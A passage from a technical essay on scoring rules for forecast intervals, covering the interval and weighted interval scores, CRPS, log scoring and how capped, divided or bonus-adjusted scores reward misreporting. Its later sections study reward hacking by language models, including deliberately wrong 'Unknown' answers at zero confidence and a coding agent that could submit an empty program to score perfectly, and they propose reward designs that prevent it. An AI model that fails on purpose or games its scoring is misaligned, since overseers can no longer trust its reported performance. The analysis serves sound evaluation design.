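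### The family of scores for central intervals

Central intervals allow much more choice. Let g be any strictly increasing function, and apply the interval score to g(l), g(u) and g(y) instead of l, u and y:

```
S = g(u) − g(l)
    + (2/α) × (g(l) − g(y))   if y < l
    + (2/α) × (g(y) − g(u))   if y > u
```

Each such score is strictly consistent for the same two quantiles if the expectations are finite. Setting g(x) = x gives the interval score, and setting g(x) = log(x) gives the log interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting's general form also allows a different function and weight for each endpoint. Citing work by Fissler and Ziegel, they note that essentially every strictly consistent score for central intervals belongs to this family, under suitable regularity conditions.

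All scores in the family have the same best report, but they can rank two imperfect reports differently. In the silver example, where the outcome was 117.6, the answers "60 to 118" and "117 to 190" both contain the truth. The answer "60 to 118" does better on the interval score because its width is 58 rather than 73. But "117 to 190" does better on the log interval score, with 0.48 against 0.68, because 190 is only 1.6 times 117 while 118 is almost twice 60.

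Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the Winkler score is, up to equivalence, the only member of the family that is both translation invariant and symmetric. Translation invariance means that adding the same number to the endpoints and the outcome leaves the score unchanged, so temperature forecasts get the same scores in kelvins as in degrees Celsius. Symmetry means that reflecting the endpoints and the outcome around zero leaves the score unchanged, so missing too high gets the same penalty as missing too low by the same amount.

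To see why, suppose the upper bound equals the outcome. The upper bound then contributes nothing, and the score is proportional to g(y) − g(l). Translation invariance requires this difference to depend only on y − l, and the only increasing functions with that property are straight lines. Symmetry then requires the lines for the two endpoints to have the same slope. The same result holds if we replace translation invariance with the requirements that the score is differentiable and that multiplying all the values by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Symmetry alone allows many other scores.

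The theorem supports the Winkler score for quantities where a difference of 10 means the same everywhere on the scale, but gives no reason to prefer it where ratios matter more. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, suggests the plain score for questions such as the year of an event in the twentieth century, and the log interval score for questions such as the number of trees in the United States.

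### What two quantiles leave out

The interval score can be applied to a full predictive distribution by scoring the two quantiles that form the interval's endpoints. Used this way, it is proper but not strictly proper, because all distributions that share those two quantiles get the same score whatever the outcome.

A standard normal distribution has the same central 90% interval, −1.645 to 1.645, as a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale 0.714, which has a sharper peak and exponential tails. A forecaster who believes either one would therefore report the same interval, with an expected score of 4.13 if outcomes follow the normal distribution and 4.72 if they follow the Laplace. But the chance of an outcome above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million under the normal distribution and about 1 in 2,200 under the Laplace. The central 50% intervals also differ, at ±0.67 for the normal and ±0.50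 for the Laplace. An honest 90% interval therefore doesn't show how large rare disasters could be.

Asking for more intervals fills in more of the distribution. Teams that submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases, hospitalisations and deaths in the United States, had to report a median and 11 central intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score for such reports. With K intervals, a median m and an interval score IS_k for the interval at level α_k, it is

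```
WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (α_k / 2) × IS_k ] / (K + ½)
```

The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the interval score, so each interval contributes the sum of the pinball losses at its two endpoints. The term ½|y − m| is the pinball loss for the median. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all 2K + 1 reported quantiles.

As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, this average approaches an integral over all levels between 0 and 1. Twice the integral of the pinball loss is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which researchers have also used as a reward for training language models. In terms of the forecast's distribution function F, it equals

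```
CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx
```

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x. An error in F over any stretch of the number line therefore raises the expected score, which makes the CRPS strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

For an honest forecaster with a standard normal belief, the expected weighted interval score is 0.80 with the median alone, 0.59 with 19 evenly spaced quantiles and 0.57 with 99, compared with an expected CRPS of 0.56. The Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles, which are the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals, give 0.50 because they include extra levels near 0 and 1, where pinball losses are small on average. Bracher and colleagues note that this choice puts slightly more emphasis on intervals with high stated probabilities than the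 CRPS does. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 intervals to evaluate epidemic forecasts.

With any finite number of intervals, the score doesn't depend on how a forecast spreads probability between the reported quantiles or beyond the outermost ones. Adding intervals also doesn't remove the score's emphasis on distance, which comes from the pinball loss. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, with means of 60 and 80 and standard deviations of 31 and 27 respectively. If the count turns out to be 190, the forecast with mean 80 has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to the outcome. The forecast with mean 60 has the better logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the actual outcome, because its wider spread made a count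 of 190 slightly more probable. Both scores reward honesty, so the choice between them depends on whether being close to the outcome has practical value.

### Two rules designed for people

The interval score's preference for central intervals is awkward if an organiser wants to know which outcomes an expert considers likeliest. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, propose a rule that pays nothing for a miss. For a hit it pays

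```
(1 − W/R)^((1 − γ)/γ)
```

where W is the width of the interval, R is the length of a range of possible outcomes that the organiser fixes in advance, and γ (gamma) is a minimum confidence level. If the belief has a single peak, the best report always consists of the likeliest values, because moving the interval towards them raises the chance of payment without changing the amount.

Schlag and van der Weele also prove that the best interval has coverage of at least γ for anyone who is neutral or averse to risk. This matters for paid experiments because most participants in economic experiments are averse to risk, and the interval score is proper only for people who want to maximise their average payment.

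The drawback is that the coverage can be far above γ, and the rule is never proper. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral expert reports an interval with exactly 90% coverage if their belief is uniform over the whole range. But if the forecaster of the delivery delay has a range of 0 to 20 weeks, the best report is "0 to 4.9", which has 99.3% coverage. If the range is 0 to 100 weeks, the best report becomes "0 to 6.7", although the belief is the same. The width therefore depends on the organiser's choice of range as well as the expert's uncertainty.

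Comparisons under a fixed range can still be informative. Schlag and van der Weele describe an experiment in which paired players each chose an effort level between 110 and 170 and guessed their partner's choice as an interval. In the second round, one group of 34 participants faced a small penalty for choosing less than the maximum, which made choices somewhat more predictable. Their intervals narrowed by 26% on average, while those of 30 participants without the penalty hardly changed in width. The experiment did not include the interval score, so it cannot show which rule works better in practice.

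Greenberg instead wanted to help people become better calibrated through an online training program. In user tests, people found the plain and log interval scores confusing. They could lose points even when their interval contained the truth, and they got no more for an outcome in the middle of the interval than for one at its edge. Someone who admitted ignorance by giving an enormous range received an enormous penalty, and a single bad answer could cancel out a good record. Greenberg suspected that the known family of proper rules was too limited to address these complaints, and the results that Brehmer and Gneiting cite largely confirm this. In that family, when the outcome lies inside the interval, its effect on the score does not depend on the endpoints, so no rule in the family can reward a well-centred interval.

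Greenberg's "Distance" rule gives up properness to address these complaints. It awards up to 10 points for a hit, with more for narrow intervals and for outcomes near the middle of the interval. An extremely wide interval earns close to zero, and a miss loses at most about 57 points. The "Order of Magnitude" rule does the same with logarithms. Greenberg calls the loss of properness a deficit of both rules.

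The deficit depends on the belief and can be large. Suppose a user's belief about the year of an event is normal with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the program asks for a 90% interval. Under the Distance rule with Greenberg's published settings, the honest interval extends 16 years on either side of the best guess and scores about 5.2 points on average. The interval with the highest average score extends about 25 years on either side and scores about 5.6. Its coverage is 99%, so a user who learned to maximise points would become markedly underconfident. The main cause is the bonus for outcomes near the middle of the interval, because widening the interval moves most outcomes closer to its centre relative to its width.

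## Changes to the formula that reward misreporting

Greenberg gave up properness knowingly, but an organiser could lose it by accident through changes that seem minor, such as limiting the penalty for one bad miss, expressing errors as percentages or giving a small bonus for a hit. The best report stays the same if the organiser multiplies the score by a positive number fixed in advance, adds an amount that doesn't depend on the report, or applies the same strictly increasing function to both endpoints and the outcome. Most other changes move it. We can find the new best report as we did in the proof, by moving one endpoint slightly and comparing the extra width with the expected reduction in the penalty for misses.

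### Flat and capped penalties

Suppose that every miss adds the same penalty M to the score, however far the outcome falls outside the interval. Raising the upper bound u by a small amount ε adds ε to the width. It avoids the penalty only if the outcome falls in the added strip, which has probability f(u) × ε, where f is the density of the forecaster's belief. Extending the interval therefore lowers the expected score only where the density exceeds 1/M. Rice and colleagues show that, in general, the best report is the set of all points whose density is above 1/M, which may be several separate intervals if the belief has several peaks.

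The density of a normal belief is highest at its centre, where it is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is more than about 0.4M, no point has a density above 1/M, so the most uncertain forecasters get their best expected score by reporting a single point with no width, as if they were certain.

Capping the ordinary penalty has almost the same effect. Suppose the penalty for a miss is 20 per unit of distance from the interval, as usual for a 90% interval, but never more than 100. It reaches the cap at 5 units. Raising the upper bound slightly then reduces the penalty only for outcomes less than 5 units above it, since the penalty for more distant outcomes stays at 100. The best upper bound therefore has 5% of the forecaster's probability in the 5 units just above it, instead of 5% in the whole tail.

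| Standard deviation of a normal belief | Width of honest 90% interval | Best width (coverage), every miss costs 100 | Best width (coverage), penalty capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.4 (99%) | 3.3 (90%) |
| 10 | 33 | 33 (90%) | 28 (85%) |
| 20 | 66 | 47 (76%) | 42 (71%) |
| 30 | 99 | 45 (55%) | 40 (50%) |
| 40 | 132 | 0 | 0 |

The cap does no harm when a forecaster's uncertainty is small compared with the cap, so an organiser who tests it on easy questions may not notice a problem. As questions get harder, the interval with the best expected score first widens too slowly and then narrows.

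Statisticians met this problem as a paradox about confidence intervals. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied losses that combine an interval's size with its coverage. Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, writes the loss as the interval's length, minus a constant k if the interval contains the true value. Apart from a constant, this is the same as adding a flat penalty of k for a miss. The task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with unknown variance from n measurements. Under the standard prior, the belief about the mean is a t distribution whose spread is proportional to s, the standard deviation of the measurements. With ten measurements, the peak density falls below 1/k once s exceeds about 1.23k, and the best interval then has length zero, so noisier data lead the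 statistician to report a more precise answer.

Rice and colleagues report James Berger's explanation that width can grow without limit but the penalty for a miss cannot, so width eventually outweighs the penalty. Casella and colleagues replaced the length with a function of it that stays between 0 and 1. This prevents the collapse, but the loss still can't hold coverage at a chosen level, for the reason that Askanazi and colleagues gave. Kabaila instead divides the length by the true standard deviation of the measurements and proves that, with a suitable k, the best report is the usual t interval. This works in a simulation, where the scorer knows the true standard deviation. But Kabaila advises against extending the idea to other problems and prefers to minimise expected length subject to a minimum coverage.

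Rice and colleagues point out that flat penalties also have a practical drawback. A flat penalty is the same for a near miss and a large one, but in most scientific work it helps to be closer to the truth.

Caps are common because they stop a few extreme scores from dominating an average. The FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting competition run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, cut off at −10. Bracher and colleagues note that this made the score improper. The cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a forecaster who thinks an outcome is less likely than that can set its probability to zero without penalty and move the difference to likelier outcomes.

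Some methods for training language models also limit rewards. *ConfClip* (2025) combines clipping with a reward for correct answers that is weighted by the model's confidence. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales a reward for stated confidence to lie between −1 and 1. Neither method scores intervals, but a designer who applied similar limits to the interval score would probably clip the whole score, including the width term.

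Suppose the total score is capped at 100. Any interval at least 100 units wide then scores 100 whatever the outcome, so a very uncertain forecaster can't do worse by stating a narrower one, and may do better. If the forecaster's belief is almost flat over the relevant range, the expected improvement on 100 is proportional to W(100 − W) + 0.05(100 − W)², where W is the interval's width. The first term comes from hits and the second from near misses. The sum is largest at about W = 47, so any forecaster with a sufficiently vague belief gets the best expected score by stating an interval about 47 units wide, whether their honest interval would be 300 units wide or 3,000.

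Bounded rewards also have a theoretical attraction. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a reward that combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for stated confidence. It proves that the best policy under this reward is both accurate and calibrated, and that the same holds if any other bounded proper scoring rule replaces the Brier score. The proof concerns confidence in right or wrong answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to intervals. Neither version of the interval score meets its conditions either, because the original is unbounded and clipping makes it improper.

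A designer can bound the score and still reward honest reports by bounding the scale instead of the penalty. For a positive quantity, we can replace each endpoint and the outcome by x/(x + 100) and then apply the interval score. This function is strictly increasing, so the score belongs to the family that Brehmer and Gneiting describe, and the honest central interval is still the best report. All transformed values lie between 0 and 1, so a 90% interval can never score worse than 20. However, errors among very large values have little effect on the score. The constant 100 sets how large the values must be for this to happen, and the designer has to choose it before seeing the outcome.

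### Asking for one level and scoring another

The coverage of the best interval depends on the penalties in the formula, not on the level the question asks for. If the score adds w for each unit of width and p for each unit by which the outcome misses the interval, the best interval leaves a probability of w/p on each side. The interval score for a 90% interval has w = 1 and p = 20, which leaves 5% on each side. If an organiser asks for a 90% interval but scores it with p = 40, the best report is the central 95% interval, because 1/40 is 2.5%.

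If someone with a normal belief honestly states a 95% interval but is scored as if for 90%, their expected score is only 4% above the minimum. If they honestly state an 80% interval but are scored as if for 95% (α = 0.05), their expected score is 36% above the minimum, and they look overconfident even though they followed the instructions. This kind of error is easy to make when a test asks for intervals at several levels but its code uses a single α. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts by AI agents, avoids it by scoring its 80% intervals with α = 0.2, and Epstein and colleagues change α to match each level they request.

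Misplaced brackets can have the same effect. The weighted interval score multiplies both the width and the penalties of each interval by α/2. If α/2 multiplied only the width, each unit of width in a 90% interval would add 0.05 to the score, while each unit by which the outcome missed the interval would still add 20. The best report would then be a 99.5% interval, with a 0.25% probability of the outcome falling on each side.

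Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) compares methods for calculating a 95% confidence interval for a mean from very few observations. One test applied each method to each of 10,000 sets of ten draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Except for Student's t, the methods in the table below are versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly giving the observations random weights. These versions differ in the distribution of the weights.

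| Method | Coverage | Average length | Score with α = 0.05 | Score with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson weights | 96.1% | 2.26 | 2.49 | 3.40 |
| Power weights | 94.0% | 1.62 | 1.98 | 3.40 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 | 1.96 | 4.50 |
| Exponential weights | 89.4% | 1.23 | 1.90 | 4.58 |
| Lognormal weights | 84.1% | 1.01 | 2.04 | 6.17 |

When α is 0.05, the value that matches 95% intervals, the best-scoring method's "95%" intervals contain the mean only 89% of the time. The paper considers this unreasonable and also scores the same intervals as if they were 99% intervals. Power weights and Poisson weights tie under that scoring, but the paper prefers power weights because the score for Poisson weights benefits from covering the mean more often than the 95% target.

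This result is consistent with the proof, which covers a forecaster with a fixed belief who chooses endpoints for an uncertain outcome. Here the true mean is fixed, the endpoints vary with the data, and each method follows a set procedure that cannot adjust to the score. The stricter α is a reasonable way to choose among finished methods, but it would be a bad target for tuning one, because tuning would push the method towards 99% intervals labelled as 95%.

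### Dividing by the outcome

Dividing each score by the true value changes which interval is best to report, because the divisor depends on the outcome. An evaluator might do this because percentages seem a natural way to combine questions about large and small quantities.

Let f be the density of the forecaster's belief about a positive quantity. The expected value of the divided score is

```
∫ [S(l, u, y) / y] f(y) dy  =  ∫ S(l, u, y) [f(y) / y] dy
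```

Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the ordinary expected score for someone whose belief is proportional to f(y)/y. That belief gives more weight to small outcomes and less to large ones than the forecaster's own. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the 5% and 95% quantiles of that belief instead of their own. The argument works for any positive divisor that depends on the outcome, as long as the integral of the reweighted density is finite.

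If the forecaster's belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity is normal with standard deviation σ, the reweighted belief is also lognormal with the same σ, but each quantile is multiplied by e^(−σ²). For σ = 1, this factor is 0.37. A forecaster with a median of 100 then has an honest 90% interval from 19 to 518, but the report with the best expected score runs from 7 to 191. The forecaster believes this interval has only a 74% chance of containing the outcome, and nearly all the misses would be above the upper bound. For σ = 0.3, the factor is 0.91 and the chance is 88%. The distortion is therefore largest when the forecaster is unsure of the order of magnitude, which is also when an evaluator is most tempted to use percentages.

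Gondian and Thiery (2026) appear to use a score of this kind in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*. They simulated 3,000 French residential buildings over six years, fitted statistical models to one year of energy use and predicted each of the other years, which gave 90,000 tests per method. For each test, they calculated the Winkler score of a 95% interval for the year's total consumption. They describe the interval's width as a percentage of the true consumption, but their formula divides it by the model's prediction. When the true consumption falls outside the interval, they also express the distance as a percentage, but they don't say of what.

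If the score is computed as the text describes, the effect is probably small. Annual consumption is fairly predictable, and if σ is 0.1, the interval that scores best still covers 94.9% instead of 95%. Optimising the printed formula could do more damage, because a forecaster who can choose the point prediction separately from the interval can make the width term as small as they like by inflating the prediction. This kind of gaming is not a concern in Gondian and Thiery's comparison, because they did not train their models on this score and they report errors in the point predictions separately.

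Dividing by a rival's score raises the same issue, because the rival's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose the forecaster and the rival both believe the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, the rival states the honest 90% interval, and the organiser divides the forecaster's score on each question by the rival's. Outcomes in the tails give the rival a large score, so dividing by it makes them count for less. The forecaster's best interval is then about ±1.43, which has 85% coverage, instead of the honest ±1.645. *EpiFlow* (2026), which uses wastewater data to forecast disease, also compares models by ratios, but it averages each model's scores before dividing. With many independent forecasts, a single outcome barely changes the rival's average, so the distortion is slight.

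### Fixed scales and logarithms

Leaving scores in their original units creates no incentive to misreport, because a sum or an average of proper scores is still proper, as Bracher and colleagues note. But a few questions may determine the result. In the silver example, the question asks for millions of ounces, so an interval from 100 to 150 million ounces has a width of 50. If the question had asked for ounces, the width would be 50 million, and the question would count a million times as much in an average with others.

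Dividing each question's score by a constant fixed in advance removes this dependence on units and leaves the best report unchanged. Brehmer and Gneiting list the M4 Competition, a large forecasting contest, among the users of the interval score, scaled or unscaled. M4 divided the score for each time series by the typical size of that series' past changes, which the organisers could calculate before the forecast period began. Reward standardisation instead uses a divisor that depends on the answers the model happens to produce. Fixed constants still affect how much each question counts, so a forecaster with limited time or a model with limited capacity may do better on the heavily weighted ones.

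The other common solution is to apply the score to logarithms. The log interval score belongs to the family of scores for central intervals, so the honest report is still the best one. The width becomes ln(u/l), and the size of a miss becomes ln(l/y) or ln(y/u). Changing the units multiplies l, u and y by the same number, which cancels because the score depends only on their ratios. Qin and Andriushchenko chose this version for their benchmark so that questions about large quantities would not dominate.

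Using the log scale changes the relative penalties for different errors. Garrabrant (2018) recommends it in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* because it keeps the lower bound important. For a forecaster with a lognormal belief and a 90% interval from 100 to 10,000, stating a lower bound of 10 instead of 100 raises the expected plain score by only 0.2%, because the upper end accounts for nearly all of it. The same error raises the expected log interval score by 30%. On the plain scale, a forecaster has almost no reason to think carefully about the lower bound of a quantity that might span several orders of magnitude.

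The log interval score needs positive numbers, as both Garrabrant and Greenberg point out. The obvious ways of dealing with zeros are not equally safe:

- Leaving out questions whose answer turns out to be zero changes the incentive. If a forecaster gives zero a probability of 20%, the honest lower bound of a 90% interval is zero. But the forecaster now gets a score only when the outcome is positive, so the best report is the central 90% interval of their belief given that the outcome is positive.
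- Adding a constant to both endpoints and the outcome before taking logarithms is safe if the organiser fixes the constant in advance, because ln(x + 1), for example, is still strictly increasing. The constant affects how much small values matter.
- Treating every value below some floor as equal to the floor is also safe if the rule applies to reports and outcomes alike. An honest report then never does worse than another, although all endpoints below the floor tie. The height of the floor can matter a great deal. If the outcome is zero and the lower bound is 1, the penalty is 138 with a floor of 0.001 and 414 with a floor of one billionth.

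For quantities that can be negative, such as a company's profit, an organiser can use the plain score with a fixed scale. The organiser can instead use a function such as the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values of either sign.

Epidemic forecasters disagree about whether to take logarithms of the data before scoring forecasts. EpiFlow calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in the field, and researchers usually calculate it on counts of cases, admissions or deaths. Bracher and colleagues value this because the score then stays on the natural scale of the data, in the units of an absolute error. A hospital that is short of 200 beds has the same problem whether it expected 300 patients or 3,000. But average scores on this scale mostly reflect large regions and epidemic peaks. Bracher and colleagues add that forecasts for several weeks ahead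 can dominate the average, especially for cumulative counts, and suggest examining each horizon separately.

The argument for logarithms is that each infection leads to more infections, so a forecaster who misjudges the growth rate is wrong by a similar factor everywhere. A 20% error means 10,000 cases in a state that has 50,000 a week, and 100 cases in a state that has 500. The larger error counts a hundred times as much on the natural scale, but about the same on the log scale. However, the log scale can give too much weight to small errors when counts are low. If the score uses ln(x + 1), an upper bound of 0 when 3 cases occur is penalized as heavily as an upper bound of 1,000 when about 4,000 occur, although missing 3 cases hardly matters in practice.

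Scoring on the natural scale and scoring on the log scale both reward honest quantiles. Teams don't need to know which one the organiser will use, since the organiser can take logarithms of the submitted quantiles afterwards. Because both scores are proper, the choice between them depends on which errors matter. An organiser with one clear purpose, such as planning hospital capacity, has good reason to keep the natural scale. The case for logarithms is stronger when the organiser wants to compare forecasting skill across places of very different sizes.

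### Bonuses for coverage

Evaluators who see low coverage may want to reward hits directly. Suppose the organiser keeps the interval score and adds a charge B for every miss, which is equivalent to a bonus for every hit. At the honest upper bound, the original costs and savings balance, but raising the bound a little further now also saves B with a small probability. The best upper bound satisfies

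```
1 − F(u) = (α/2) × (1 − B × f(u))
```

so it lies above the honest quantile wherever the density is positive. The best interval is therefore too wide. How much too wide depends on the units. With B = 10 and a normal belief, the best "90%" interval has 91% coverage if the standard deviation is 10, 95% if it is 1 and 99.4% if it is 0.1. A bonus that corrects overconfidence on one kind of question can thus cause underconfidence on another.

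Criteria that combine average length and overall coverage can instead favour intervals that cover less often than they claim. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* tries a formula modelled on the F1 score, which computer scientists use to balance two kinds of error in classification. In the test with ten exponential draws, the formula rated lognormal weights best, although their nominal 95% intervals had only 84% coverage. Changing the balance between coverage and length generally switched the formula's preference from the shortest intervals to the longest, and it rarely favoured those in between.

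Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, show that explicit coverage terms can work if the designer restricts what the model can do. Their system, TabCon, reads a dataset and produces a confidence interval for the value of an unknown function. In an earlier training stage, it learned three distributions for the error of its estimate: a general one, one for datasets where the general one gives intervals that are too narrow, and one for datasets where those intervals are too wide. The training loss for these distributions combined two proper scores, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true error and the CRPS.

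Reinforcement learning then trained only the component that decides how to mix the three distributions. Its reward has four parts:

- a reward for intervals shorter than those of the general distribution
- a penalty for coverage away from the target, with a much larger penalty for too little coverage than for too much
- an extra penalty if coverage is worse than with the general distribution alone
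- a penalty for intervals that leave very different probabilities on the two sides.

The last part matters because a reward for only coverage and short length would favour the shortest interval over the central one. On four groups of test data, TabCon's 95% intervals had coverage of 95.5%, 95.3%, 95.6% and 96.5%. Intervals taken directly from the underlying model's predictive distribution were 13% to 148% longer, although much of that difference arises because those intervals describe future observations and not the function itself. Versions of TabCon without the reinforcement learning stage had about the right coverage on average, but some had clearly too much or too little on particular kinds of data.

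All four coverage figures are slightly above the target, as one would expect from a reward that punishes low coverage more heavily. TabCon can only mix three sensible distributions, so it can't game the coverage target by stating an enormous interval on most questions and an absurd one on the rest. Ye and colleagues could also measure coverage accurately during training, because they generated the data and knew the true function. Neither safeguard applies to a language model that writes its own endpoints for questions with one outcome each.

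### Whole-number endpoints

Requiring whole-number endpoints is harmless when the outcome is a count. The forecaster's distribution function then rises only at whole numbers, so every level has a whole-number quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting include this requirement in their definition and consider it a useful way to reduce the number of possible reports.

When answers must be whole numbers, honest intervals can cover more than the stated level, as in the earlier counting example. Epstein and colleagues' questions have answers in whole powers of ten, so an answer of 3 means roughly 1,000. Suppose a model gives the exponent 3 a probability of 92%, and 2 and 4 a probability of 4% each. Its 5% and 95% quantiles are both 3, so the honest 90% interval is "3 to 3", which covers 92%. If the model instead gives 3 a probability of 88%, and 2 and 4 a probability of 6% each, the honest interval is "2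 to 4", which covers 100%. An evaluator who expects exactly 90% coverage on such questions will underestimate how overconfident a model is.

When the outcome is continuous but the endpoints must be whole numbers, each best endpoint is one of the two whole numbers next to the true quantile. Rounding has a negligible effect if the units are small relative to the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10, it raises the expected score by at most about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 1 and a belief centred on zero, the forecaster has to choose between ±1 and ±2, and ±2 is better. It has 95% coverage and an expected score 5% above the unrounded minimum. An organiser can avoid this by allowing decimals or choosing smaller units.

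## Settings in which the exact score rewards something other than honesty

The proof that the honest interval is best assumes that the forecaster minimises their expected score, that someone else has chosen the question, and that nothing the forecaster does affects the outcome. If any of these assumptions fails, even the exact interval score may reward something other than an honest report.

### Choosing what to forecast

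The best expected score depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. The outcome exceeds the upper bound of an honest 90% interval with probability 5%. The score multiplies the size of a miss by 20, so the expected penalty for misses above the interval equals the average distance of those high outcomes from the bound. The same is true below the lower bound. Adding the width gives the honest interval's expected score, which is the average of the highest 5% of outcomes minus the average of the lowest 5%. For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, this difference is 4.13σ.

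Suppose a model can choose to forecast either a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 or one with a standard deviation of 10. An honest interval for the harder quantity has an expected score of 41.3. If the model instead picks the easier quantity and states its mean as a single point, claiming complete certainty, the expected score is 16.0. Lower scores are better, so the gain from picking the easier quantity outweighs the penalty for expressing no uncertainty.

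A model that may skip questions can also improve its average by answering only where its belief is narrow. If the organiser gives each skipped question a fixed score K, a model with normal beliefs should skip whenever its expected score, 4.13σ, exceeds K, though it should still state an honest interval when it answers. Subtracting the score of a published reference interval from the model's score works better. If a skipped question then counts as zero, the model has no reason to skip, because it can get zero by copying the reference and expects to do better wherever its own quantiles differ. But if it can choose the questions, it will favour those with a poor reference interval or with units that make score differences large. Using a fixed list of questions and penalising refusals removes that choice.

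The link between uncertainty and the score also has a benefit, because it rewards forecasters for gathering evidence that reduces their uncertainty. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a proper score to train a language model that searches a dated news archive before it gives probabilities for an event. They split its shortfall from the best possible forecast into an information gap, due to evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to probabilities that don't match the evidence it did find. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. By swapping which model gathered the evidence and which one read it, they found improvements in both evidence gathering and forecasting.

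The excess score of an interval splits in the same way. But the argument assumes that searching doesn't affect the event. An evaluator can't tell from a lower score alone whether a model has learned more about the world or made the world easier to predict.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

When the score depends on the model's own performance, the model can make the outcome easier to predict by failing deliberately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They study models that answer a question and state their confidence c that the answer is right. The reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one.

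Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, so a model that states confidence c gets f(c) = −(1 − c)² if its answer is correct and g(c) = −c² if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly has an expected reward of −0.24 if it tries its best and honestly states 60%. If it instead writes gibberish and states a confidence of zero, it gets 0, the highest possible reward, and its stated confidence is still perfectly calibrated.

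To prevent this, the best expected reward must rise with the model's chance of being right. For an honest model with chance c, the expected reward and its slope are

```
E(c) = c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c)
slope of E(c) = f(c) − g(c)
```

The slope is this simple because, under a proper rule, a tiny change in the stated confidence has no effect on the expected reward at the honest report. Only the higher chance of earning f instead of g matters. A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, checking this near zero confidence is enough. Tan and colleagues prove that a rule has a weak form of resistance to hacking, in which failing on purpose never raises the expected reward, if and only if it meets this condition, is proper, and has an f that never falls and a g that never rises as confidence increases.

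*Beyond Binary Rewards* combines the Brier reward with one point for a correct answer, which just meets the condition. Doubling the Brier term breaks it, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model with less than a 50% chance of being right would do best by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. If a logarithmic term replaces the Brier term, that threshold is about 65%.

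Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, under each reward. One of their datasets consists of questions about supplied sources, two of which were removed at random to make some questions much harder. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a correct answer, confidence ignored | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
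| One point plus the Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| One point plus twice the Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point plus the logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy falls by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model stops attempting questions it would probably get wrong. Near the end of training, some answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

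The incentive did not always have this effect. On one mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier term hardly changed accuracy, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On the second dataset, a model trained with a reward that meets the condition also lost a lot of accuracy, scoring 33% on easy questions compared with 53% for a model trained with the reward that ignores confidence. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model is failing on purpose.

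The argument also applies when a model forecasts its own results, but not when it forecasts outside quantities such as the silver deficit. In those forecasts, the model has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose, and an interval that misses on purpose only scores worse. Suppose a coding agent writes a program and states a 90% interval for how many of 100 tests the program will pass. If the agent tries its best, it expects the program to pass 70 tests, with a standard deviation of 10, and its best expected score is about 41. If it submits an empty program, which passes no tests, it can state "0 to 0" and score 0, the best possible score.

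The organiser can also reward success, as in Tan and colleagues' scheme. A bonus for each test passed doesn't depend on the interval, so the honest interval is still best for any given program. In this example, a bonus of 0.6 per test is enough to make trying worthwhile, since 0.6 × 70 = 42. A bonus of 2/α, or 20 per test, is enough for any belief under which extra effort doesn't lower any quantile of the number of tests passed. The effort then raises the average of the highest 5% of outcomes by at most 20 times as much as the overall average, and it doesn't lower the average of the lowest 5%. The best expected interval score therefore gets worse by at most 20, the size of the bonus, for each additional test passed on average.

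### Forecasts that change the outcome

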